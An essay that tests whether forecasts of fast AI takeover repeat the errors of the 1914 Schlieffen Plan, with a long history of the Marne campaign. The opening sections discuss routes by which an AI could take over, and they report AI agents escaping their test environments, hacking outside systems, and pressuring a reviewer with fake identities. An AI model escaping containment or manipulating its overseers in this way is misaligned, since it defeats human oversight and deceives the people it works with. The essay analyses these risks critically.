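# Whether forecasts of fast AI takeover repeat the errors of the 1914 war planners

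## The comparison with 1914 and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers fear that an AI system could seize control of humanity within a few years, or even days. One objection to their forecasts is that they resemble the war plans of 1914. The usual example is the Schlieffen Plan, under which Germany expected to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Germany instead ended up in a four-year war, which it lost.

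Critics say that the war planners of 1914 and forecasters of AI takeover make the same three mistakes. In the critics' view, both groups count on an opponent who will not adapt in ways that spoil the plan (the passive-opponent assumption), depend on many steps happening on schedule (timetable precision), and trust in an opening action that settles the contest before the other side can recover (a decisive first move). The war plans reflected a belief, widespread before 1914, that attackers held the advantage and wars would be short. Historians call this belief the cult of the offensive.

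Defenders of the forecasts give two answers. The first is that generals write war plans to carry them out, whereas most people who describe an AI takeover want to prevent it, and a mistake in a warning does less harm than a mistake in an attack. The second is that a machine that plans far better than any human might foresee the resistance, leave slack in the schedule and keep a second move ready. Defenders can give the first answer and still admit that the scenarios contain errors, but the second requires them to deny this, or at least to deny that the AI would make the same errors.

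### Takeover, and why an AI might attempt it

A fast takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, against human wishes, within days to a few years. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes takeover from a group of people using AI to seize power, and from a world that AI has made too complex for people to steer. He then asks what humanity would lose. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over people (domination), take away their capacity to build a decent daily life (incapacitation), or exclude humanity from the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). Much of the takeover literature is about disenfranchisement. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

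*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a range of paths to AI takeover, from a single system that cooperates at first and then suddenly turns hostile to a gradual handover in which AI replaces people in one economic and political role after another. The comparison with 1914 is persuasive only for takeovers near the sudden end of this range, because a gradual handover needs no timetable or opening attack.

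Bales sets out the usual argument for why an AI might try to take over. Some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, either because developers build them that way or because training happens to produce this behavior. Money and technology help with nearly any goal, and more of them usually helps more, so such a system has a reason to keep acquiring them. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that its goals are ones people would endorse. Researchers call an AI misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, says more bluntly that an AI will conclude that acquiring as much power as possible is a useful sub-goal, whatever goal people assign it (reported in Garton Ash, 2026, *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*). Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts parts of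 the argument and partly because he expects people to act on the risk.

Events in 2026 give the argument some support. Garton Ash lists agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that broke out of the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked into outside systems. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure a human reviewer into approving the code. These agents were pursuing assigned tasks by means nobody had approved, and none was trying to run a country.

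In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, examines how an AI would get from there to beating an army. He describes three routes, which an AI might combine: taking control of the weapons that armies already have, building its own, or using threats or persuasion to get the armies not to fight. He thinks the break-outs deserve serious concern but doubts that they are early signs of any of these routes.

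### Superintelligence, decisive advantage and friction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, place it one stage beyond artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. AI could move quickly from general intelligence to superintelligence if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Rendall and colleagues think the work of AI coding agents is arguably an early form of this loop.

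Speed matters because it can create a lead. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chooses. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who believe in such an advantage expect whoever first automates AI research to pull further and further ahead, use the lead to develop new weapons, and then be able to disarm every rival with little loss to itself. The winner in this scenario is usually a state that keeps its AI under control, whereas in a takeover scenario the winner is the AI.

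This concept limits what the passive-opponent charge can prove. People may adapt cleverly and still lose to an attacker who already holds such an advantage, so a scenario that skips their countermeasures at that stage leaves out little. The charge is stronger when applied to the earlier stage, while the AI is still building its lead and people could still take it away. Analysts disagree about whether any lead could grow so large. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

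Friction wears down a lead. In his 1832 book on war, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz used the word for the accidents, errors, delays and resistance that separate war on paper from real war. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) built friction into simulated nuclear crises played by AI models by occasionally making a move escalate further than the player intended. At least one such accident occurred in 86 percent of matches. The game's designers chose how often accidents happened, so the figure does not estimate their frequency in real wars, but it gives an idea of how rarely a long contest goes as intended once accidents are possible.

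Steckler's examples are more homely. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department ran part of its nuclear command system on 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He himself answered for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and he writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. An army that modernises this slowly frustrates its own generals, and it would frustrate an AI that wanted to steal it. (The same slowness would also hamper the people trying to respond to an attack, which critics mention less often.)

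### Plans, forecasts and threat models

The comparison with 1914 tends to conflate three kinds of text. A plan describes what its author intends to do. A forecast describes what its author thinks is likely to happen. A threat model is a defender's description of how an attack could succeed, written to prevent it.

How much a mistake in a plan matters depends on who is using the plan. Suppose a sheet of paper describes the theft of a painting in five steps: enter through the skylight, get past the guard, disable the alarm, remove the canvas and leave by van. The guard step is wrong because the museum has changed his rounds. A thief who follows the sheet goes to prison. An insurer who relies on it gets the odds wrong. If she gave each step an 80 percent chance, she would put the chance of all five succeeding at 33 percent (0.8⁵), and cutting the guard step to 10 percent would lower that to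 4 percent. For the museum's head of security, the mistake costs the wages of a second guard he did not need. He would be ruined by an omission, such as a cellar door the sheet does not mention.

The cellar door also matters to the insurer. Suppose it offers a separate way in, also with a 33 percent chance of success, and the guard's new rounds do not cover it. Correcting the step with the guard then lowers the chance that at least one route works from 55 percent to only 36 percent. But that calculation assumes that a thief who fails at the skylight can come back and try the cellar. If the first failure brings the police, the second route adds very little. So a forecast with many routes can still hold if one step is wrong, provided that a failed attempt does not alert everyone.

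Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, made a pure forecast when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes this remark but sets it aside. The estimate doesn't include a sequence of steps, so critics can't fault it for relying on a tight timetable, but they also can't check its reasoning from the number alone. *Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) offers a threat model instead. It grants that any one path to takeover is "highly contingent", so it proposes mapping many paths together, a method it takes from computer security.

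A story can give exact dates without having timetable precision, which requires that the outcome change if a step comes late. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, imagines an American AI assuming total control of US national security on 27 May 2030 and its Chinese counterpart responding within 12 hours. The story would come out much the same if the American system took control in June. It also allows for an opponent that reacts. The two systems destroy each other, advanced technology is lost with them, and neither side is sure who won.

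In most takeover scenarios, a human author makes a forecast or gives a warning by describing an AI that carries out a plan. So the reply that these scenarios are warnings does not fully answer the charges. If the AI's plan would fail, a forecast that relies on it overstates the probability of takeover, however good the author's intentions.

The superhuman planner is a better answer here. No human can write down the plan that a much better planner would choose, so a real AI might do better than the one in the story. This keeps takeover possible but doesn't support the particular steps in the story, and it gives critics little to test if a forecaster relies on it. It also assumes that the AI that attempts a takeover is the superhuman one, when a weaker system might try first and plan badly.

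### Who makes the comparison

Few critics of takeover scenarios mention 1914 by name. The closest comparison is in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a commentary that treats the Schlieffen Plan as a case of a common error, in which an aggressor acquires new technology, forms a theory of rapid victory and attacks. It also cites Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Putin's attack on Ukraine, though it allows that rapid victories sometimes happen. But the commentary addresses national leaders who might trust AI to win a war for them. It also speaks of a "partial advantage" in AI, whereas many takeover scenarios give the attacker an overwhelming one, so the lesson applies only in part. The historian Garton Ash instead called Hiroshima the most obvious analogy for an AI disaster.

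Writers more commonly invoke 1914 to warn that an AI race could slip out of leaders' control. Bove (2023), in *Fortune*, reported former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger's view that Washington and Beijing were in a "classic pre-World War I situation", in which neither side had much room to make concessions and AI added to the danger. World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* likens the race to the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany. This warning is about people blundering into conflict with each other, so it could be sound even if every takeover forecast were wrong.

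The case against the takeover scenarios therefore mostly combines arguments that critics have made separately. Steckler concedes that no single obstacle to a military takeover is insurmountable, but argues that an AI would have to clear all of them, and that its chance of success shrinks with each one. The forum post *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* argues that opponents would fight back. While a company with the first human-level AI was still refining prototypes, running trials and waiting for regulators, its competitors would be lobbying hard to hobble it. Adam Elkus, who writes on strategy, objects to scenarios of one sudden blow, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that the scenario *AI 2027* makes humanity's defence too weak.

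These critics object to different things, an army in one case and a market in another, so a scenario can avoid one criticism and still be open to the next. Avoiding all of them is harder. An AI that takes its time can absorb delays and recover from accidents, but it also gives people longer to notice. Steckler himself says that the physical obstacles would take substantial time to overcome, and that the world would grow more alert to the risk in the meantime. An AI that strikes early meets less resistance but has less room for error.

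The same four questions apply to a war plan, a coup and an AI scenario. Who has to remain passive for the plan to work, and for how long? How many steps must go right, and does a delay in one ruin the later ones? If the first move fails, can the attacker try again, or has the failed attempt exposed it? Is the planner a general, a machine that plans better than any general, or a human author guessing what such a machine would do?

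## The German war plan of 1914 and how it failed

In 1914 Germany lay between two allies, France to the west and Russia to the east. The German General Staff, which planned the army's wars, thought Germany would lose a long war against both, so it planned to use the railways to beat France first. According to Porte's *Transports ferroviaires et automobiles*, the dense French and German networks could bring an army to war strength in under two weeks, whereas Russia needed more than a month just to get its mobilised men to their depots. Germany could therefore put most of its army in the west for a few weeks. If it beat France in that time, trains could carry the army back across Germany to meet the Russians.

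In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, said he wanted to defeat the French within six weeks of the start of operations. French forts blocked the common border, so he meant to go around them through Belgium. His predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, had described such an attack in a 1905 memorandum, though historians dispute whether he meant it as a real war plan. The right wing, the armies at the northern end of the German line, would swing through Belgium and northern France like a door hinged near Metz. They would then come around behind the French and force a battle that would end the war in the west.

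Moltke sent about four-fifths of the army west. The historian Terence Holmes counts 34 corps, with 970,000 front-line troops, whereas Schlieffen's memorandum had called for 48½ corps and 1.36 million. A full-strength corps had some 44,600 men, including drivers and bakers, 16,250 horses and 2,550 vehicles, according to *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*, and on the march it filled about 29 km of road. A day's march was at most 32 km, so the last men in the column were only setting out when the first had nearly finished. Moltke therefore could not have fixed a shortage of men on the right wing just by adding more. The historian John Keegan calculated that the roads had no room for them.

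The First Army, on the outer edge of the German advance, had the farthest to march. Under Schlieffen's schedule, converted to 1914 dates, it was to pass Brussels by 23 August and reach Abbeville, near the Channel, by 1 September and Évreux, west of Paris, by 7 September. It had nine days to cover the 220 km from Brussels to Abbeville.

Moltke changed the route to keep the Netherlands neutral as a channel for imports. The 600,000 men of the First and Second armies therefore had to pass through a gap 19 km wide at the Belgian fortress city of Liège, and they needed its railway lines quickly and undamaged. By 1914 the General Staff allowed only until the fifth day of mobilisation to seize the city, so the attackers had to move within hours of the mobilisation order.

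### What ran on time

The railway part of the plan worked. In peacetime the General Staff had printed tables for the first four days of mobilisation that listed each division's trains, times and stops for watering the horses. (These details come from a 1935 article by a Major During, which Raúl M copied to a military history forum.) Trains then delivered seven armies along a 500 km front. The French did just as well. According to *Du plan stratégique au plan de transport* (Lepage, 2012), they ran more than 5,200 trains to bring their army to the frontier and finished on the evening of 18 August, as planned, with about twenty accidents.

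Both staffs were running trains on their own track, with their own crews, and nobody was shooting at them. Past the frontier the Germans controlled much less, and yet the marching kept to schedule too. *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* gives the First Army's progress after the fall of Liège:

| Dates | Stretch | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 August | Liège to Mons | 155 km | 22 km a day |
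| 23–30 August | Mons to Cantigny | 165 km | 24 km a day |
| 30 August–5 September | Cantigny to the Marne | 110 km | 18 km a day |

That is 430 km in twenty days, with several battles on the way, and very close to the 22 km a day set by the army's field regulations. The First Army's right wing reached Chantilly, north of Paris, about five days before Schlieffen's schedule called for German troops there. But the schedule put the First Army itself about 150 km farther west by then, on the other side of Paris.

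Counted from the fall of Liège, Moltke's six weeks would have lasted until 27 September, but the right wing began its retreat on 9 September, in the fourth week. IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute, quotes a letter of 20 August in which a colonel on the General Staff wrote that the whole business would be over in six weeks.

So lateness doesn't explain the defeat. A critic who faults the plan's precise timetable must be making the narrower claim that it could set only the German army's pace, when the plan also depended on how quickly the French could move to stop the Germans from getting round them.

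### Opponents who did not wait

Strong Belgian resistance, the arrival of a British army and Russia's sudden advance into East Prussia all hurt Moltke's campaign. According to German History in Documents and Images, the Germans anticipated none of the three. That is too strong in Britain's case, since Moltke had expected as early as 1908 that the British would join France.

The Belgians weakened the German right wing more than they delayed it. The last forts at Liège held out until 16 August, but the First Army had reached Mons a week later. Goodlad points out in *Miracle on the Marne* that German commanders had to take troops from the right wing to contain the Belgian army. The Belgians also wrecked bridges and railway lines, which restricted German supply, according to Cheshire Roll's *Battle of the Marne*. The historian Martin van Creveld found that Schlieffen had identified in advance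 some of the demolitions that caused the worst delays, but had then relied on luck.

Britain entered the war at midnight on 4 August, after German troops had crossed into Belgium. French railway officers had a transport plan ready for the British army, and 340 trains carried about 115,000 soldiers and 45,000 horses from the ports towards the Belgian border, according to Lepage (2014), in *Dans les embarras de Rouen*. Goodlad puts the force at barely 100,000 in August. The British finished assembling on 27 August, four days after their first battle, at Mons. Their army was tiny beside the French army of about two million, but it mattered because it stood near the open end of the Allied line, which the German right wing had to get round.

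The Germans had made a reasonable estimate of when Russia would be ready and assumed that it would not attack before then. Goodlad writes that the Russians mobilised faster than the Germans had expected, but also that they sent troops into East Prussia in mid-August, long before their whole army had assembled. In response, on about 25 August, Moltke sent two corps and a cavalry division east from the Second and Third armies, which weakened the German right wing at a critical moment. These troops arrived after the Germans had destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, so they missed that battle, and they missed the Marne as well. HistoryNet's account of the Marne names the wrong two corps, but it raises a good question about whether one of the corps could have filled the gap that later opened in the German line.

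The French army was Germany's most important opponent. France opened the war with an offensive into Lorraine and the Ardennes, which failed. Goodlad puts French casualties in the offensive at about 260,000, while the French official history gives 206,515 for the whole of August. By 24 August Joseph Joffre, the French commander, had dropped his plan and started on another. He dismissed generals he thought unfit, including, by his own count, two army commanders, ten corps commanders and 38 division commanders. Some of his soldiers changed their methods as quickly. According to Le Gall (2023), in *Marne, Battles of the*, the 47th infantry regiment charged in the open at Charleroi and was fighting from trenches two weeks later.

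General Alexander von Kluck, who commanded the First Army, came close to admitting that the plan assumed a passive opponent. He told a journalist in 1918 that every battle plan allowed for soldiers who would die where they stood, but he called it "a thing upon which we never counted" that men who had retreated for ten days and slept on the ground half dead with fatigue could then get up and attack. Kluck had reasons to praise the enemy who beat him, but HistoryNet also quotes a letter from Karl von Wenninger, a Bavarian officer at German headquarters, who expressed the same astonishment on 9 September, before anyone had a defeat to explain.

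Moltke's staff had studied possible French counter-moves, including one from Paris, but they underestimated how soon a beaten army could make one. Saying that they expected the French to be passive therefore overstates their error.

### Trains against boots

French resilience would have mattered much less if Joffre had not moved spare troops by train from Lorraine to where he needed them, some 300 km away. On 26 August he broke up his army in Alsace and sent a corps formed from it to Paris. An infantry division and a cavalry division followed two days later. Between 31 August and 2 September, according to HistoryNet, he took four more corps, another infantry division and another cavalry division from his eastern armies. These transfers strengthened the centre and left of the Allied line, as Porte notes, and helped Joffre build a new Sixth Army near Paris under General Michel-Joseph Maunoury.

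This worked because rail was much faster than marching. French military trains ran at only 30 km an hour, but one could leave every half hour, or 48 a day on each line. According to Lepage, a corps filled between 60 and a little over 100 trains, so on a single line the last train left between one and a quarter and a little over two days after the first. A journey of 300 km would take each train ten hours, so the whole corps would arrive in under three days. On foot, at 22 km a day, the same journey would take two weeks. A corps that set out on foot from Lorraine on 31 August would have reached Paris on 14 September, after the battle was over.

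Two weeks before the Battle of the Marne, the Germans were winning almost everywhere. When the battle began on 6 September, 44 German infantry divisions faced 56 Allied ones, by Goodlad's count.

Lepage puts the capacity of the German railway network at 720 military trains a day and that of the French at 480, but beyond the frontier the Germans depended on damaged Belgian and French lines. Van Creveld found that in places three armies had to share one line, which brought each its minimum of six supply trains a day. Moving a single corps would have taken all eighteen daily trains for three to six days, leaving none for food or shells. The corps would then have had to march from the last working station to the front, which by early September would have taken another four or five days.

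The Germans' disadvantage grew with each success. As the French retreated, they moved closer to their own stations and depots, while the Germans moved farther from theirs. Winning a battle gained the Germans ground but did not help them bring up fresh men to exploit the victory, and the French could use the following week to bring up reinforcements. By then Joffre could see where the Germans were going, so he could choose where to send them.

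Physical limits explain only part of the failure. Moltke had some 331,000 soldiers on his left wing but never moved a large number of them to the right. HistoryNet blames technical difficulties and "downright stodginess". A quicker commander who started in mid-August, before the right wing had gone so far, might have got some of those men into the battle.

The French also had transport problems. They lost the best cross-country lines in the north, and those that remained lay far behind the front, as Lepage records in his study of British transport. Many of the taxi drivers who carried reinforcements out of Paris on the night of 7 September got lost in the dark, and the first to return for a second load ran into slower ones still on their way out. Much of the infantry went by lorry anyway, according to Goodlad. These problems hardly mattered, because most of the troops Joffre needed were already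 in place.

### Beyond the railheads

The German army that reached the Marne was in poor shape. Goodlad puts its losses in the first month of the war at 265,000 men killed, wounded or missing. The horses that pulled its guns and wagons were also wearing out. Only one division, the 22nd Infantry, recorded its horse losses from the start, and it lost about 30 percent of its horses. Across the army, exhaustion, saddle sores and bad shoeing killed more horses than the enemy did.

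It is uncertain how far the troops had outrun their railheads, the last stations their trains could reach. The historian David Stahel puts the armies on the right wing about 100 km beyond the nearest railhead. Brewminate's *Supply and Logistics in World War I*, a weaker source, gives up to 100 miles (160 km) for the leading divisions.

Historians disagree more seriously about how this affected the German armies. Stahel describes underfed horses taking a week for each round trip and a right wing disastrously short of ammunition, and Le Gall also writes of shortages of food and shells. Van Creveld accepts that the troops went hungry on some days but denies that this lost them the battle. He argues that the harvest was in the fields, that the army's few motor lorries kept supplies moving, and that, as far as he could establish, no unit lost a fight for want of supplies. In his view, supply problems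 would have mattered after a German victory, because most of the armies could not have pursued the French very far. If he is right, the distance from the railheads limited what the Germans could have gained by winning at the Marne but doesn't explain why they lost. On either view, they had advanced about as far as they could without stopping.

Moltke's control over his armies had also weakened. He directed the campaign from Koblenz and then Luxembourg, about 240 km from the fighting, and made little use of telephones, cars or aircraft to stay in touch with his generals. He believed they knew his intentions from the peacetime manoeuvres and that an officer sent from headquarters could tell them anything else. But orders took hours or days to arrive, and some never did. Joffre, by contrast, spent much of the same fortnight in his car, visiting his generals.

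On 30 August Kluck, on the German right wing, decided to pass east of Paris rather than west, so that he could support the Second Army and cut the French off from the capital. He thought that he had knocked the British out of the war and that the French troops on his right were scattered survivors, according to History of War's *First Battle of the Marne, 5-10 September 1914 (France)*. Those troops were actually Maunoury's new army, and Kluck's turn exposed his flank to Paris, where Joffre's trains had been unloading troops.

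Kluck's mistake may have mattered less than it seems. Holmes argues that the Germans lacked the men to pass west of Paris in any case. Schlieffen had calculated that getting past a French line from Paris to Verdun would take 33½ corps, and Moltke had only 22 there.

### The Marne

When Maunoury attacked, Kluck turned his army to face him, and a gap of about 50 km opened between the German First and Second armies. On 9 September the British and the French Fifth Army were advancing into it. Moltke, whose headquarters were far from the front, had sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch there with authority to order a retreat if he thought it necessary. By the time Hentsch arrived, pilots had reported British troops crossing the Marne, and the Second Army's commander, Karl von Bülow, had decided to retreat. Kluck then had to retreat too. The Germans withdrew behind the river Aisne and dug in.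 Cheshire Roll gives the length of the retreat as about 72 km.

Casualty figures vary widely. Goodlad repeats the older totals of about 250,000 each for the French and Germans and 12,700 for the British. HistoryNet gives about 67,700 Germans and 1,701 British, and puts French losses at about 40 percent of the official total for September, which works out to 85,000. Its German figure comes from reports that the armies filed every ten days, which makes it more trustworthy than a round number. The sources also disagree about the length of the front, which Goodlad gives as 100 miles (160 km) and Le Gall as 300 km.

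HistoryNet calls the Battle of the Marne a "close-run thing", but a German victory there would probably not have decided the war. Goodlad thinks that if Kluck and Bülow had refused to retreat, the most likely result was the same stalemate somewhat closer to Paris. Gerhard Tappen, Moltke's chief of operations and an incurable optimist during the campaign, conceded after the war that the British would have fought on even if Paris had fallen. Goodlad also thinks that one more defeat might have broken French morale, and France did collapse within six weeks in 1940. But Germany would have needed a political collapse to win, and its plan had no means of producing one on a given date.

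The historian Holger Herwig writes that the generals who knew the German war plan counted on victory within weeks and had no "Plan B". Few people could have asked for one, because the General Staff had not shown its deployment plans to the chancellor, the foreign office, the navy or its Austrian allies. On 10 September the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary: "Schlieffen's notes have come to an end and so have the wits of Moltke." Four days later the Kaiser put Moltke on sick leave, and Falkenhayn replaced him.

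The plan he inherited had failed, but the army was not beaten. The Germans held the parts of France that had produced 64 percent of its iron and half of its coal before the war, and at the Aisne their tired men in trenches stopped attacks as well as the French had. Each side then tried to get round the other's northern flank, and the railways again helped the Allies. Between 11 September and 13 November the Allies ran more than 6,000 trains, including empty ones, and reached the North Sea first, while the Germans had to make long detours over the Belgian network, as Lepage describes. After that, neither side had an open flank to attack. Germany had survived the failure of its first move and could try again, but it now had to fight the long two-front war that the plan was meant to avoid.

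## Whether the planners of 1914 were mistaken or knowingly gambled

Scholars disagree about why the German General Staff chose to attack in 1914. Some think German leaders wrongly believed that attackers held the advantage. Others blame the army as an organisation, which favoured attack regardless of what its officers knew. A newer school holds that the leading generals expected a long war and attacked anyway, because they thought their chances would only get worse with time. These explanations have different implications for other planners, because a cleverer general staff would have avoided some of these errors but not others.

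### The belief in attack

Stephen Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) is the classic argument that the planners were mistaken. Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all made defence easier, as four wars between 1861 and 1905 had shown. Yet soldiers and civilians across Europe increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. Some Belgian officers even wanted their small army to attack so that it would not be ignored.

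Ferdinand Foch, a French general who later commanded the Allied armies, thought he could prove mathematically that faster-firing guns favour the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000, and each man fires once a minute, so the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

If 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders all get guns that fire ten times faster, the difference in bullets fired per minute grows, but the ratio stays at two to one. Suppose every bullet is equally likely to hit someone, whoever fires it. Each side then loses men in proportion to the number of enemies still shooting, so the difference between the squares of the two numbers stays constant during the fight. It starts at 2,000² − 1,000², or 3 million, so about 1,730 attackers (the square root of 3 million) are still standing when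 the last defender falls. The rate of fire doesn't appear in this calculation, so the faster guns only bring the same result ten times sooner.

Even that overstates the attackers' chances, because they have to cross open ground while the defenders lie in a trench. Suppose the crossing takes five minutes, the attackers cannot shoot as they run, and one in fifty of the defenders' bullets hits an attacker. At one shot a minute each, the 1,000 defenders fire 5,000 bullets and hit 100 attackers. At ten shots a minute, they hit 1,000, and the attackers arrive with no advantage in numbers.

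Not every believer in attack was this confused about firepower. The German military writer Friedrich von Bernhardi accepted that defence was the stronger form of fighting, but thought attack was far superior in the conduct of a war as a whole. One of his reasons was that a larger army takes longer to move into position to defend itself. Joffre's rapid movement of troops by train in 1914 counted against that argument.

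Van Evera also found that many Germans expected other states to give in to a strong power ("bandwagoning") rather than unite against it ("balancing"). In February 1914 the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted that Britain would stay neutral: "We have not built our fleet in vain." Moltke had advised small countries such as Belgium to "rally to the side of the strong", and on 3 August, the day before German troops crossed the border, he still hoped that the Belgians would come to terms. Both men applied the passive-opponent assumption to politics, but Britain and Belgium fought.

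The generals did not always rely on British neutrality, though. Moltke called Britain "peace loving" in 1913, but his staff still planned for a British army in France. Scott Sagan's *1914 Revisited* (1986) attributes the confidence in British neutrality to Germany's political leaders.

Much of the evidence for a general belief in quick victory is what people said in public or to diplomats. The Kaiser told departing soldiers that they would be home "before the leaves have fallen from the trees", but a leader might say that to encourage them whatever he believed. The Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks, which is better evidence but still an outsider's account of what the staff thought.

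The German planners had also studied the recent Russo-Japanese War closely, according to Oliver Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), in 1914-1918-online. They saw that the Japanese had kept attacking, suffered immense losses and won. They gave the German field army more heavy artillery so that it could break strong positions. Stein still finds a cult of the offensive in the German army. Its officers disagreed about how long a war would last but agreed that Germany had to attack.

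### Staffs that preferred to attack

If the officers knew this much, their agreement needs another explanation. Jack Snyder (1984) argues in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive* that attacking served the interests of general staffs. An attacker chooses where and when to fight, so his staff can plan more of the campaign in advance. Attacking also gives diplomats a smaller role, and the promise of a quick, easy victory brings an army prestige and support. Officers train for war and expect it, so they tend to favour fighting before an enemy grows stronger.

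None of this requires officers to want war. Van Evera (2001) argues in *Militarism* that armies raise the risk of war as an unwanted side effect of protecting their own interests. He rejects the old charge that they start wars because their livelihood depends on war.

Snyder's best evidence is that the German staff set aside results it disliked. Schlieffen's own war games had shown that the French could defeat his attack by moving troops by rail, as Joffre later did. Early drafts of the plan discuss this danger, the supply problems and the shortage of men. Later drafts omit these problems, although nobody had solved them. In 1890 the elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had defeated France in 1870–71 and was the uncle of the Moltke of 1914, had proposed dividing the army equally between east and west and standing on the defensive. After Schlieffen took over in 1891, the staff refused to consider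 this, and Germany adopted something like it only in 1915.

In 1912 the staff tested an attack on Russia in a war game, and the French overran Alsace-Lorraine before the Germans could win in the east. But the staff had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and cut the German defence to an unrealistic size. Games played around 1900 had shown that even a small German force could hold the French in Alsace-Lorraine. Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* has a chapter called "The 'Necessary' Is Possible". The staff had decided that Germany needed a quick victory, so it looked for reasons to think it could have one.

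The French and Russian cases support the theory because the two armies adopted offensive plans at different times and for different domestic reasons. French politicians wanted shorter military service, and both sides of that debate agreed that short-service conscripts could only defend. Officers who wanted longer service therefore had a reason to insist on attacking. In 1911 they got rid of a commander-in-chief who planned to defend the Belgian border with reservists, and Joffre replaced him. In Russia, one group of generals wanted to attack Germany and another wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian could make them choose, so Russia planned both attacks without enough men for either.

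The theory fits German politics less well. Snyder and Stein agree that civilians left war plans to the soldiers, but Stein describes a General Staff that was weak in peacetime. The War Ministry, which answered to the chancellor, decided how many soldiers the army had, and it turned down many of the staff's requests. Large increases came only in 1912 and 1913, after the chancellor had called for them. If the staff favored attack to get a bigger army, it waited twenty years for one. But the staff could write the war plan as it chose, and Snyder found the clearest signs of bias in that planning.

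Sagan objected that Snyder and Van Evera had left out the political reasons for attacking. An army that only defends its own border cannot help an ally on the other side of the enemy. If France had stayed behind its forts, Germany could have turned most of its army against Russia. Russia likewise had to attack Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia. Sagan also cited France in 1938 and 1939, when its defensive strategy left it unable to protect its allies in Eastern Europe. He also denied that attacks were bound to fail. Success depends on the ratio of forces at the point of attack, and he thought the German attack had come close to succeeding.

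This argument is convincing for France and Russia, but less so for Germany. Germany's main ally, Austria-Hungary, needed help against Russia, and Snyder notes that the Austrians complained about how little the Schlieffen Plan offered them. So loyalty to an ally doesn't explain why most of the German army went west. Sagan instead points to particular opportunities that gave Germany reason to think the plan might work. Russia mobilised slowly, a surprise attack might take the railway junction at Liège intact, and nobody in Berlin could be sure what Britain would do. The first two would not last, because the Russians were speeding up their mobilisation and the Belgians could block the gaps between the forts at Liège.

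### A war before 1917

Several historians have questioned whether the German generals believed in a short war. Stig Förster (1995) uncovered much of the evidence in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914*, and Holger Herwig took up the subject in *Germany and the short-war illusion* (2002). Keir Lieber (2007) went furthest in *The New History of World War I*, arguing that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open". In his view, they provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

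Doubts about a quick victory went back at least to the elder Moltke, who thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could repeat his own over France, because every country now had railways and could deploy as fast as Germany. According to Lieber, internal documents show that senior staff officers generally expected a war of attrition, hugely costly in lives and money, if they did not win fast. The officers who best understood this risk were among the keenest to fight.

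The younger Moltke also acted on his doubts. He kept the Netherlands neutral to protect imports, which would have mattered little in a six-week war. He also wanted to stockpile supplies for a long war, as Stein records, but the War Ministry stopped him. Officials there assumed that a modern economy could not sustain a long war and that whoever lost the opening battles would give up. On this question the ministry was mistaken, not Moltke. He could still plan to beat France in six weeks even if he thought success unlikely.

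A general with such doubts would attack only if waiting looked worse. Under a programme adopted in 1913–14, Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent and its officer corps by 29 percent over four years. It was also building railways towards the German border, which would bring its troops to the front sooner. The German General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be so strong that Germany could no longer hope to win. Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* argues that the fear was narrower than this, and that German generals felt sure they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but not Russia and France together after about 1917.

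German leaders expected Russia to keep growing stronger after 1917, rather than peak then and decline, so they could not hope to wait out the danger. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to bother planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since he thought the Russians would be there in a few years anyway. Jagow wrote to one of his ambassadors on 18 July 1914 that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk one if it came. During the war Bethmann admitted that it had been preventive "in a certain sense", and gave the army's reasoning in 1914 as "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years!"

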